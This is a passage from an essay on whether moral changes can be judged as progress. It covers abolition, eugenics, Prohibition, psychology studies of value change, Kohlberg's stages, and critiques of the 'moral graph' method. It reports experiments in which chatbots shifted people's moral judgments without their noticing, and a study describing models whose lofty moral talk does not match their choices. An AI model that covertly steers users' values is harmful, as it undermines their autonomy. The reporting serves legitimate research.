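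Lane's point about meaning is also less secure than it sounds. A defender of slavery in 1750 had examples that he considered clear progress, probably including the conversion of Africans to Christianity, and he could have said that anyone who disagreed did not understand the word "progress".

### If abolition had failed

Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, doubts that abolition was bound to happen. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he points out that slavery existed in classical Greece, Rome, much of the Islamic world and large parts of Asia. People in many of these societies questioned it, and slaves sometimes rebelled, but he finds only one lasting and successful campaign to end it, which began in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we should expect several independent movements. Brown thinks that if history had gone slightly differently, there might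 have been no such movement at all.

This argument is strong for the centuries before 1780 and weak for those after. Once Britain had abolished its slave trade and begun pressing other countries to do the same, a second, independent movement had little chance to appear. Abolition might also have needed a rich and secure country with a large reading public, as Buchanan and Powell suggest, and Britain may have been the first such country. Brown rejects the idea that wealth and education would eventually have ended slavery anyway. Nobody can settle the matter, but there is at least a serious possibility that slavery could have survived into our own time.

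Suppose the abolitionist campaign had collapsed in the 1790s, when war with revolutionary France made British reformers look disloyal, and nobody had revived it. Philosophers would still have written about moral progress, but their model cases might have been laws that limited flogging or stopped owners from selling children away from their mothers. If they had focused on the heroes, they would have found humane planters, missionaries and conscientious officials, and might have concluded that progress happens when responsible people soften an institution without overturning it. Their theory would have fitted their cases as well as Kitcher's fits his. They might have described the abolitionists much as we describe the campaigners for Prohibition, as sincere people who went too far.

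It doesn't follow from Brown's argument that abolition was only a change and not progress. People can discover a truth by luck, as a man does when he happens to wake up and finds his house on fire. But the argument does undermine any use of abolition's success as evidence that it was right.

It helps to ask whether each piece of evidence would exist if the change had failed. Today's near-universal condemnation of slavery probably would not, but the escapes Anderson cites would, since slaves ran away while slavery was still secure. The case for abolition is strong because so much of the evidence for it would exist either way. In the town that stopped hiring relatives, the rejected applicants' accounts of how they got through the winter would also exist either way, but the general satisfaction with open hiring would not.

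### Two reforms that later generations reversed

In the early twentieth century, many people who thought of themselves as progressive supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Sweden sterilised a similar number, not all of them against their will, and kept its law until the 1970s. Supporters said they were preventing suffering and speaking for future generations, whom earlier moralities had ignored. Testing for inclusivity would not have reliably warned people against eugenics, because a eugenicist could say that he was the one extending moral concern.

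Asking whether the people affected got a hearing would have worked much better. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had classed as "feeble-minded". Her lawyer had sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses in her defence. Virginia also relied on testimony that Buck's baby daughter was not quite normal, though the girl later made her school's honour roll. Anyone could have seen in 1927 that the hearing was a sham, without knowing any genetics or having a view on the rights of disabled people. Kitcher's conversation would also have exposed the error if people like Buck had taken part as equals, but a panel of the respected experts of the day might well have approved the sterilisation.

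People would have learned little from living with the policy, because its promised benefits lay generations away, but they could calculate how slowly it would work. Many eugenicists thought feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait, which appears only in people who inherit the gene from both parents, so healthy carriers pass it on. If the gene has frequency *q* and nobody who shows the trait has children, the gene's frequency after *n* generations is *q*/(1 + *nq*). A trait found in one person in a hundred (*q* = 0.1) would take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years, to fall to one in a thousand. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this sort in 1917. Some eugenicists responded by proposing to track down the carriers as well.

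Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, would have passed the test that eugenics failed. Its opponents could vote, publish and lobby, but 46 of the 48 states ratified the constitutional amendment. German American brewers did struggle to get a fair hearing while the country was at war with Germany. Experience, rather than this test, revealed the problem. The evangelist Billy Sunday had predicted that the country would turn its prisons into factories, but the federal prison population nearly doubled between 1925 and 1930.

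Drinking fell sharply at first under Prohibition and stayed below its earlier level for years, so the campaigners were right about something. People who call Prohibition a mistake are also judging it from after its repeal, and a doctor who counted only deaths from drink might disagree with them. A reform's repeal no more proves that it was a mistake than its survival would prove that it was progress. It is better to ask which of the reformers' claims turned out false, and whether their opponents had said so beforehand.

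### A fairer test of the criteria

In a better test, researchers would write down their criteria before choosing any cases. They would then choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as taking every campaign in a given century that sent the US Congress more than a set number of petitions. This rule would include abolition, and also the failed campaign of the 1810s and 1820s to stop the post office from working on Sundays.

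Next, raters who had no part in choosing the criteria would apply them using only documents written before the outcome. Abolition would be a poor case because the raters would recognise it at once. Fischhoff avoided this problem by choosing events that his students hadn't heard of, and researchers could choose local campaigns or campaigns in other countries. Each case file would have to include the losing side's reasons in its own words, with any predictions it made, so that the raters didn't have to rely on the winners' account of them.

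Including failures makes lucky patterns much rarer. In the earlier example, a meaningless feature had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in all three model cases. The chance that it is also missing from seven failed or reversed campaigns is 1 in 128, so it would fit all ten cases only about once in a thousand times. Of the forty features, we should expect none to fit all ten by luck.

Deciding which campaigns count as progress is hard because the researchers would have to rely on their own values. They could score only the cases on which the heirs of both sides now agree, though both may be wrong. Or they could score only the factual predictions, but that would leave out how much each gain or loss mattered. Even so, if a criterion counted nearly every winning campaign as progress and hardly any losing ones, the researchers would learn that it was probably picking out the winners.

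## Can people tell an improvement in their own values from a mere change?

Psychologists can describe a change in someone's values to one group of people and the reverse change to another. If people can recognise an improvement, they should respond differently to the two versions, and their preference for the values they already hold should not fully explain the difference. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun the campaign against slavery to see how people would judge it if the other side had won.

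### Becoming who one really was

People often say that someone who changed for the better became who they really were. Psychologists call this supposed real person the "true self". Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two earlier experiments on this idea with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about people whose behavior had changed. About half read, for instance, that a police officer had changed for the better, and the rest that the officer had changed for the worse. Participants then rated how true each person now was to the deepest part of themselves. On a nine-point scale, changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23.

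So people tell the two directions apart when nearly everyone agrees which is which. The second experiment used changes that divide Americans. Four were towards conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious, and four were towards liberal ones, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives rated the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. Ratings of the conservative changes ranged from 4.34 among extremely liberal participants to 7.03 among extremely conservative ones.

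When values are contested, whether someone seems to have found her true self depends heavily on who is judging. If an employer stops hiring his cousins, one town will think he has found his true self and the other will think he has strayed from it. The participants were judging strangers, but there is little reason to expect people to judge themselves with more detachment. Participants rated their own true selves as morally better than the average person's, 83 versus 72 out of 100.

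This matters for the moral graph because its question resembles Lee and Feldman's. Lee and Feldman asked whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new view. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a gain in wisdom as a change that clarified what had been important to the person "all along". A participant might therefore call a change wise mainly because the new view is close to her own values.

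That can't fully explain the trial's results, since Republicans and Democrats often agreed that a third value was wiser than either of theirs. But they would also agree if both sides already liked the third value. Lee and Feldman's "liberal" changes included a greedy person becoming generous, which most conservatives presumably welcome too, and conservatives rated the liberal changes only about half a point lower than liberals did.

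### A decline that begins at birth

People don't always judge the present more favorably than the past. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions, asked of about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morals had got worse. Surveys in 59 other countries gave nearly the same figure.

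Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at what people said about the morals of their own time, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before. They found 107 such questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with more than four million respondents. The answers had not got worse, as they should have if morals had really declined for decades.

People may have lowered their standards, and so give worse behaviour the same marks when they answer vague questions about kindness. This is less plausible for specific questions, such as how often someone has carried a stranger's shopping in the past year.

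In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's own experiments, 347 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were in 2020, in the year the participant turned 20 and in the year the participant was born. The averages were 4.28, 4.89 and 5.20. Older participants saw a larger decline overall, but only because they were looking back over more years. When researchers asked about people who lived before the participant's birth, the perceived decline shrank, disappeared or reversed. Since the perceived decline starts around the participant's birth, whenever that was, it almost certainly comes from how people judge the past rather than from a real change in morality. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad things about others in the present, and that their memories of bad things in the past fade or soften.

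These surveys mainly measure beliefs about whether people live up to kindness and honesty, values that hardly anyone has given up. Americans more often reported progress on some issues where values themselves had changed, with 59% saying that the treatment of African Americans had improved and 50% saying the same of gay people. So the same public can believe that people have become worse and that the treatment of some groups has improved. The first belief seems to be wrong on the facts, apart from any question of values. Someone judging her own change can make the same kind of mistake if she misremembers what she was like.

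### Remembering the earlier self

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 how important ten values, such as security, success and pleasure, were to them. Some then gave the answers they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the answers they expected to give in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the past decade. The gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50.

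If this is right, people at every age tend to think their values have largely settled. A woman of 30 who believes she has worked out what matters will probably believe the same at 40, when her values are somewhat different. Her confidence is weak evidence that she is right, because she would have it at any age.

However, the study compares predictions with memories. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had no data on how much anyone's values had changed. They did have such data for personality. Over about ten years, the match between a person's two sets of scores was 0.52 in a study that followed people over that time, 0.51 when people recalled their earlier personality and 0.65 when they predicted their future one (a higher figure means less change). This suggests that people remembered the amount of change roughly correctly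 but predicted too little. Nobody made the same check for values, and *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* warns that the way people see their values changing can differ substantially from what happened. Jarrett also points out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction, in which case "no change" is their best guess.

People can also misremember their own behavior in self-serving ways. In the experiments in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, people divided money between themselves and anonymous partners five times, and later tried to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even though they were paid for accurate answers. This happened mainly among people who had given less than they themselves thought fair.

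This error leads people to understate their old faults, though one might have expected them to exaggerate those faults to look improved. A man who remembers his stingy younger self as fairly generous will underestimate how much he has improved, or miss a decline in someone he thinks was always decent. Letters, diaries and old friends are better evidence of the starting point than his own memory.

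### Choices that flip without a reason

Even if someone's two different choices are accurately recorded, their values may not have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in such things as years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and how long a transplant would extend their lives. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

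When people were shown the same pair of patients more than once, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when almost everything favoured one patient. They changed their answers more often when the considerations were balanced, when they took many features into account and, modestly, when they thought for longer.

Someone who gives her less usual answer 20% of the time will contradict herself about a third of the time if asked twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). She might easily mistake the second answer for a change in her values and find a reason for it.

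Some of the change looked systematic. Participants whose choices were steadiest came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and begun to ignore the other features. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices. About 150 people answered repeated pairs differently and also seemed to change how much weight they gave each feature from session to session.

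An AI trained on such choices has the same problem. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's decisions, and one type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, its errors for the least stable group also increased with time since training. Developers could give more weight to recent answers, which is right if people are learning, or average all the answers, which is right if people are wavering. The choices alone don't show which approach is right, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers must also ask people for their reasons.

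The study covers only days and asks laypeople about hypothetical patients, so it doesn't show how much people's values drift over years. But it is relevant to the moral graph, where each participant judged a story once. If 70% of people lean towards calling a change wise, and everyone gives the opposite of their leaning 20% of the time, the expected share of yes answers falls to 62%, and the chance that most of a group of fifteen will say yes falls from 95% to 83%. Moral graph elicitation does ask about reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, but participants judge reasons that an AI has written for them.

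### Two chatbots, two moralities

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an AI's reasons can move people. The researchers gave 124 people twenty moral dilemmas in which someone could do harm, which would sometimes achieve a greater good. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue either from moral rules or from overall consequences. The researchers used each person's pattern of answers to calculate two scores, one for respect for rules and one for concern with outcomes.

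The two groups began with almost identical scores. After the conversations, the group that had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, which scored 0.98 higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, with no further conversation, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a comparison group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. The rule-based chatbot again raised respect for rules, by 0.77 standard deviations relative to that group. Lyu and colleagues linked this rise to less willingness to vote for any of eleven new policies, from mandatory vaccination to the death penalty, although the conversations were not about those policies.

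This closely resembles the case of the two towns. Random assignment determined which morality people moved towards, so the movement itself can't be evidence that either was an improvement. Lyu and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had become wiser. If both groups had said yes, that would have shown that people's own sense of having become wiser is weak evidence of improvement.

Teng and colleagues shifted the same people's moral judgments in both directions. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency. Both shifts were still present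 two weeks later, and ratings didn't change after neutral conversations.

Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, some of the movement could be extreme answers becoming less extreme when people answered a second time. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this out. Their overall measure of persuasion, 0.18 standard deviations at first and 0.41 after two weeks, is also much smaller than the effects for each direction. More troublingly, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. If people can't feel themselves being persuaded, researchers can't find out by asking them whether a story swayed them.

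It is less clear how much the reasons matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people's judgments even without an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, how far people conformed to an AI's moral answers depended on whether it gave reasons, with a difference of 0.80 standard deviations between the groups. People may also change their minds on dilemmas that seem emotionally harder. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) predicted that AI counterarguments would change more minds about diverting a runaway trolley onto one person than about pushing someone into its path, but did not find this difference.

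None of these experiments used stories about a change in values. Lyu and colleagues' participants each exchanged nearly fifty messages with their chatbot, so three short stories should have less effect. But a moral graph story only has to get participants to answer yes to a question about a fictional person, which is probably easier than changing their values.

### The same pair with the story turned round

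Klingefjord and colleagues defend the stories by comparing them to deliberation, in which people hear one another's reasons before they vote. But in deliberation someone usually argues the other side, while participants in the trial heard only GPT-4's case for one direction.

Those answers matter because Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows to the graph itself, with people checking its work. They cite the trial as evidence that people can assess claimed gains in wisdom. To do that, people must not only approve good changes but also reject bad ones that come with an equally good story.

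The trial lacks a control that shows the same pair of values with a story in the opposite direction. In the trial's example, the narrator gives up discipline for curiosity after a conversation about astronomy. In the reverse story, a narrator who has always followed her curiosity has a half-built boat and three unfinished novels. A friend who practises the cello every morning invites her to a concert. She starts to work on one thing every day, whether she feels like it or not, and realises that her curiosity had needed discipline all along.

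Researchers would randomly assign participants to see one version or the other. Suppose 80% approve of the move to curiosity and 70% approve of the move to discipline. If the move to curiosity is the real improvement, approval is only 8/7 times as likely for the improvement as for its opposite, so each approval is very weak evidence. If the figures are 80% and 20%, approval is four times as likely for the improvement, and the method has passed a serious test. A third group should see the two values with no story, to measure the stories' effect.

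Researchers would need about 290 answers in each direction to reliably tell 80% from 70% for a single pair. Estimating an average over the whole graph takes far fewer answers per pair. Repeating the original trial with 500 participants and half of its stories reversed would give about 750 answers in each direction, enough to detect an average gap of roughly six percentage points.

The reversed stories would have to be as good as the originals. GPT-4 may be biased towards curiosity and so write a weaker story for discipline, in which case participants' rejections of that story would only reflect the model's bias. People who live by each value could write some of the stories instead, and other readers could check that both versions are equally well written.

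Participants could approve of both directions without being gullible. A rigid person may grow wiser by learning curiosity, and a scattered person by learning discipline. Both stories would then be true. But the gain depends on where the person started, so an arrow from one value to the other would be a mistake unless the graph recorded that starting point as part of the context.

Klingefjord and colleagues report no such control, so the nearest substitutes are Lee and Feldman's paired changes, which involved no persuasion, and Lyu and colleagues' opposed chatbots, which involved a lot. In Lee and Feldman's experiment, people told better from worse when the difference was obvious, but followed their own politics on contested changes. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people moved in whichever direction the chatbot argued. For pairs such as discipline and curiosity, where neither direction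 is obviously worse, the reversed stories would therefore probably win considerable approval.

Anyone can try a rough version of this on their own life. The man who came to despise pity has a story in which he stopped being naive. He could also write the opposite story, in which a hard man nurses a dying friend and finds that his contempt was mostly fear. If the second story convinces him as much as the first, his own story was never much reason to think he had improved. He would do better to look for facts about his life that only one of the stories can explain, such as which people he stopped helping and what became of them.

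## Are wiser values simply those of a later stage of development?

If people would approve of a change in either direction, their approval can't show which direction is an improvement. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, however, held that people everywhere go through the same stages of moral reasoning in the same order, and that once they understand the reasons of a later stage, they find them better and don't go back. If he was right, "wiser" could simply mean "from a later stage", and people could tell whether a change was an improvement by checking which value belongs to the later stage.

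As a young man, Kohlberg worked as an engineer on an old freighter carrying refugees from Europe to Israel, as Crain (1985) recounts in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*. He later saw his theory partly as an answer to the Nazis, and to social scientists who had no grounds for calling Nazi morality worse than any other.

### Six kinds of reason

Kohlberg told people short stories about hard choices and asked what the person should do and why. In the best-known story, a woman is dying, and a druggist charges ten times what it costs him to make the one drug that might save her. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to let him pay the rest later. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their answers, so two people at the same stage can disagree about the theft.

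| Stage | A reason to steal | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | He'll get into trouble if he lets her die | He'll go to prison |
| 2. Self-interest and exchange | He may need her help one day | He gains nothing if he's in prison when she recovers |
| 3. Others' approval | A good husband would do it | His family would be ashamed of a thief |
| 4. Law and duty | He vowed to look after her | Society would fall apart if everyone stole when desperate |
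| 5. Rights and social contract | A law that puts property before life needs changing | People have agreed to change bad laws by lawful means |
| 6. Universal principles | Anyone who might turn out to be the sick woman would put life first | Others may need the drug just as badly |

Psychologists call the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional. An employer who hires his cousin because a decent man looks after his own is giving a stage 3 reason, and one who opens the job to everybody because everybody has a right to be considered is giving a stage 5 reason. If those were the townspeople's reasons, the first town moved to a higher stage and the second moved to a lower one.

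Kohlberg's main evidence for the order of his stages came from 58 boys in the Chicago area, whom his group interviewed every three or four years for two decades. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported in 1983 that none of them skipped a stage and that they slipped back only about one time in twenty. An older scoring method had given much less orderly results, and Kohlberg's group had revised it partly for that reason, so the 1983 findings are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem.

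The order also holds up fairly well outside Chicago. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found that people rarely skipped stages or went backwards. Boyes and Walker (1988) concluded in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory* that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. But Snarey found stage 5 mainly in cities and among the middle class, and not at all in traditional village societies. The evidence for a universal order is therefore much stronger for the first four stages than for the last two.

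### Why later was supposed to be better

Many changes happen to people in a fixed order without being improvements. Most people's close vision, for example, gets worse in middle age. Bina, a philosopher who works on moral progress, distinguishes moral development, which researchers can describe without judging it, from moral progress, which is a change judged to be good.

Kohlberg argued that each stage can settle conflicts that the one before it can't. Someone at stage 3 wants to be loyal to the people around her, and is stuck when two of them expect opposite things. At stage 4 she can settle the conflict by following the law, but that doesn't help her decide whether the law is fair. At the highest stage, everyone imagines being in each of the other people's places and drops any claim they couldn't defend from there. In one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, a druggist charges more for a drug than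 a dying woman's husband can pay. The druggist can't keep insisting that his profit comes first once he imagines being the woman, but she can imagine being him and still think that her life comes first.

This is a real argument, but it's an argument in moral philosophy, and many philosophers reject it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, Kohlberg annoyed them by seeming to give Kant's ethics scientific backing while disproving its rivals. He added to the annoyance by promising, in the title of his first long paper on the subject, to show how to commit the naturalistic fallacy (inferring what ought to be from what is) and get away with it. His researchers also scored the interviews using categories from moral philosophy, so it's not surprising that the top of the scale looks like a particular moral philosophy.

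Kohlberg's own data contain a good example of why a later view isn't necessarily a better one. He and Richard Kramer found that about a fifth of their subjects became cynical after leaving high school and began to talk as if morality were only a matter of what each person wants. This came after conventional morality, so by the order alone it should have been an advance. Kohlberg eventually classed it as a passing phase, "stage 4½". He may well have been right, but he based that judgment on his idea of good moral reasoning rather than on the order of the stages.

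He later argued, more modestly, that his moral claims would be weakened if the psychology failed but couldn't be proved by its success.

### People like reasons from above their own stage

The best evidence for Kohlberg's view comes from experiments that tested which reasons people prefer. In 1969 James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg gave schoolchildren advice about his dilemmas, some of it one stage below the child's own reasoning and some one or two stages above. The children tended to think the higher advice better, but they often simplified it when they tried to put it in their own words. In 1973 Rest found that high-school seniors who understood a stage usually understood the earlier ones too. They mostly preferred the highest stage they understood, even if they didn't reason that way themselves.

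No other research in psychology comes as close to the question of which of two values is wiser. Like the participants in the moral graph trial, these students judged reasons that others had written, without being told which belonged to a later stage.

In 1982, Lawrence Walker went further by exposing children of about ten to thirteen to arguments from below or above their own stage. Those who changed nearly always moved up one stage, even after hearing arguments from two stages up, and arguments from below did not move them down. Testing both directions is roughly the control that the moral graph trial lacked. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that adults moved whichever way the chatbots argued, but those chatbots argued for rules or outcomes, which are not successive stages.

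Higher-stage reasons tend to sound more impressive, and people may have preferred them only for that. To control for this, Rest put some grand but meaningless statements into a later questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, and threw out the answers of people who chose too many of them. The moral graph could do the same by including a few beautifully written values cards that don't mean anything.

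Politics is harder to rule out. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues had university students take Rest's test twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a political radical or a conservative would. Right-wing and moderate students got higher scores when they answered as radicals, so they could identify the supposedly more advanced reasons but preferred others. Emler's group concluded that among adults the difference between conventional and principled reasoning is mostly political. Rest's side replied that a student can recognise what a radical would say without understanding it. That's possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that anyone who prefers a lower stage hasn't understood the higher one.

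Taken together, the experiments are quite good evidence that children come to prefer reasons that take other people into account, but much weaker evidence that an adult who prefers duty or tradition to individual rights is at an earlier stage of development.

### Care, duty and the sacred

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, pointed out in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his long study had followed only boys. She described two eleven-year-olds who discussed the Heinz dilemma. Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought he should talk to the druggist again, and worried about who would look after his wife if he went to prison. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought Amy had seen a different problem, about how not to abandon anybody.

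Gilligan also interviewed 29 women who were deciding whether to have an abortion, and found in their answers another sequence of stages, with a different highest stage from the first. It led from looking after oneself, through sacrificing oneself for others, to care that includes both oneself and others.

Gilligan's claim that men and women reason differently has weak support. A meta-analysis of 113 studies by Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde in 2000 found only small differences: women used care reasoning more than men by 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning more by 0.19. Her complaint about Kohlberg's scale still stands, because it doesn't depend on whether women or men give answers like Amy's. Kohlberg responded by narrowing his theory to reasoning about justice. This was a reasonable defence, but it meant giving up on ranking values in general, so the theory can't help a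 parent choose between discipline and curiosity.

Richard Shweder and colleagues criticised Kohlberg's scheme on different grounds. In a 1987 study they compared people in Chicago with people in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar. Hindus there considered a son's having his hair cut and eating chicken the day after his father's death one of the worst of the listed offences. Shweder argued that a morality of duty and sacred order can be as carefully reasoned as one of individual rights, but that Kohlberg's scheme classes it as convention anyway. If so, Snarey's villagers might have shown no stage 5 reasoning because raters using the scoring manual couldn't recognise their best arguments.

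Haidt (1993) found a similar divide both within and between countries. Students at elite universities saw offensive but harmless acts as matters of convention or taste, while most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong. The people who design stage theories and AI systems mostly come from the first group.

Kohlberg's defenders can fairly answer that the critics make cultures too uniform. *Moral Development in Culture* reviews work finding that concerns for autonomy and interdependence coexist in both Western and non-Western societies, so it is a caricature to say that Indians have duties and Americans have rights. But this reply also undermines Kohlberg, because it suggests that people don't outgrow one concern as they develop the other.

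Edwards, who studied adults and adolescents in Kenya in the early 1970s, reports that some of the theory's supporters even suggested that the whole human species had moved up the stages as its societies became more complex. Few psychologists would defend this now, and the surviving versions of the theory are weaker. Rest and his colleagues replaced the distinct steps with a gradual shift in how often people use each kind of reasoning. In 2007, John Gibbs, Snarey and others reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries and found good support for a path from superficial or self-interested reasons to ones based on mutual trust and a shared social order. Gibbs had dropped the postconventional stages from his version of the theory. Jensen and McKenzie propose separate paths for the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity, so that a person may grow within one without giving it up for another.

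The remaining evidence is enough to show that moving from pure self-interest to taking others seriously is an improvement, which hardly anyone disputes. People do dispute whether moving from convention to individual conscience is one too, and there is little evidence that it is.

### The commandment and the conscience

One case in the moral graph trial involves exactly this step. A woman's "Religious Adherence" card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasizes personal conscience.

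Klingefjord and colleagues were pleased with this outcome. They had an AI model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, from 1 to 5, and told it to look for slogans, attempts to persuade the reader and "strong normative judgments about the lives of others". Her message scored highest of all the answers to the abortion question. The researchers regard her card as less ideological than that message, and the winning value as even less ideological.

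That last criterion is not neutral, and it would count against an abolitionist's petition too. Almost by definition, the scale gives high scores to values that leave each person to her own conscience and low scores to values that tell people what God requires of them.

The losing card also reads like a list of Kohlberg's lower stages. It has ChatGPT attend to feelings of loyalty, to actions that fit the user's religious beliefs, and to the consequences of not adhering to them. Most readers would think something else wiser. But GPT-4 wrote the card, and it left out the most thoughtful parts of what she had told it, which were that she had been scared, had not thought through her actions, and had learned to consider how others would feel. It also left out the chatbot's own remark that she seemed to value maturation and reflection. The card that beat hers had "personal growth" in the title.

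The arrow might still represent a gain in wisdom. Many Christians believe that obedience is worth little without inner conviction, and one of them could come to see conscience as what had mattered about adherence all along. That would meet the trial's definition of "wiser". But this woman's own life went more or less the other way. She had gone from relying on her own judgement, which she came to think self-centred, to relying on the Bible, so she may well see relying on personal conscience as something she grew out of. By the better-supported part of stage theory, which describes a move from self-concern to concern for others, her change was progress.

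Klingefjord and colleagues probably didn't put a stage theory into the method on purpose. They draw on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, not on Kohlberg, and they judge each gain in wisdom within one context, with no final principle at the top. If the graph leans towards autonomy anyway, that probably came from the American participants or from GPT-4.

### Models that talk like stage 6

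In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models six moral dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other models score the answers on Kohlberg's scale. The scoring models placed 86% of more than 600 answers at stages 5 and 6, where about 20% of human adults reason, and only 10% at stage 4, where about half of adults do. The smallest model averaged 5.17. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference to the scores.

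Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, welcomes this sort of result. He treats Kohlberg's order of stages as an order of improvement and says recent chatbots seem to have reached the highest ones. Kasat and colleagues, by contrast, call it "moral ventriloquism". They think models learn to talk about rights and dignity because companies' training rewards such talk. Some mid-sized models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, which supports their view. Their other main argument is that the models, unlike people, reason at the same stage whatever the dilemma. I don't think this counts for much, since Kohlberg expected the same of anyone who had properly reached a stage. They also concede that the top stages closely resemble what the training rewards, so a high score may show only that Kohlberg's scale and the training share an ideal.

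It hardly matters for the moral graph whether the models' moral language is sincere. A writer who always uses the language of rights and conscience will tend to make any move toward those ideas sound like learning. GPT-4 was not one of the 13 models, though its close relative GPT-4o was, with an average of 5.22. Answering a dilemma is also a different task from writing a story about someone's change of heart. So there is reason to suspect that GPT-4 tilted the graph, but no proof.

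Other papers take the stages for granted. *EMNLP* (2025), which profiles models acting as teachers, describes postconventional reasoning as the level for people of 15 and older, although most adults never reach it. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) are more careful in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*. They asked eight models to estimate how many of their own hard decisions fell at each stage, and warn that this tests only how the models describe themselves, because models do not develop through childhood.

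Models can also misjudge a person's stage of development. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) compared AI and human raters on a scale from the psychologist Robert Kegan, in which adults move from living by the expectations of those around them to living by values they have worked out for themselves. The AI usually came close to the human rating, but when the two disagreed, the human gave the higher stage in 31 cases and the AI in 13. An AI that underrates people in this way might mistake a faith they have thought through for one they hold because others expect it.

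Without rerunning the trial, researchers could test whether the graph's arrows follow stages of development. Raters would place each of the 85 cards on Kohlberg's scale without seeing the arrows, and the researchers would then count how many arrows lead to a higher stage. Suppose 60 of the 100 arrows join cards from different stages. If stage had nothing to do with wisdom, about 30 would lead up, and 38 or more would do so only about one time in forty. The true probability would be a bit higher, because many arrows share a card. A second set of raters could sort the cards by Jensen and McKenzie's three ethics, to see whether the arrows tend to lead from community and divinity to autonomy.

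A strong upward trend wouldn't show whether wisdom or bias caused it. Distinguishing the two would require devout people to write some of the cards and stories.

### Growth as seeing more and thinking further

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral growth more abstractly, as expansion in breadth and depth. Breadth is how many people, groups and relationships someone takes into account, and depth is how far she follows the consequences. The paper cites Kohlberg's later stages as an example of depth.

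Nobody has unlimited time to think, so considering more people and relationships leaves less time for looking ahead. In Kanwal and colleagues' model, considering *b* people and relationships over *H* steps takes α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ units of thinking, and the total can't exceed a fixed budget. If the constants are 1 and the budget is 60, someone who considers 5 people and relationships can look 11 steps ahead, but someone who considers 20 can look only 2 steps ahead. Widening one's concern can therefore make one's judgement worse, and they, like Buchanan and Powell, don't think that progress has to mean wider concern.

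They define progress as a fall in expected regret, the gap in value between the best possible action and the one a person's way of thinking leads her to choose. One of their examples is an online forum with two extremists, a well-connected user and two moderates. Punishing the extremists and the well-connected user seems best to someone who looks two steps ahead, but over ten steps the resentment this causes makes it better to punish only the extremists.

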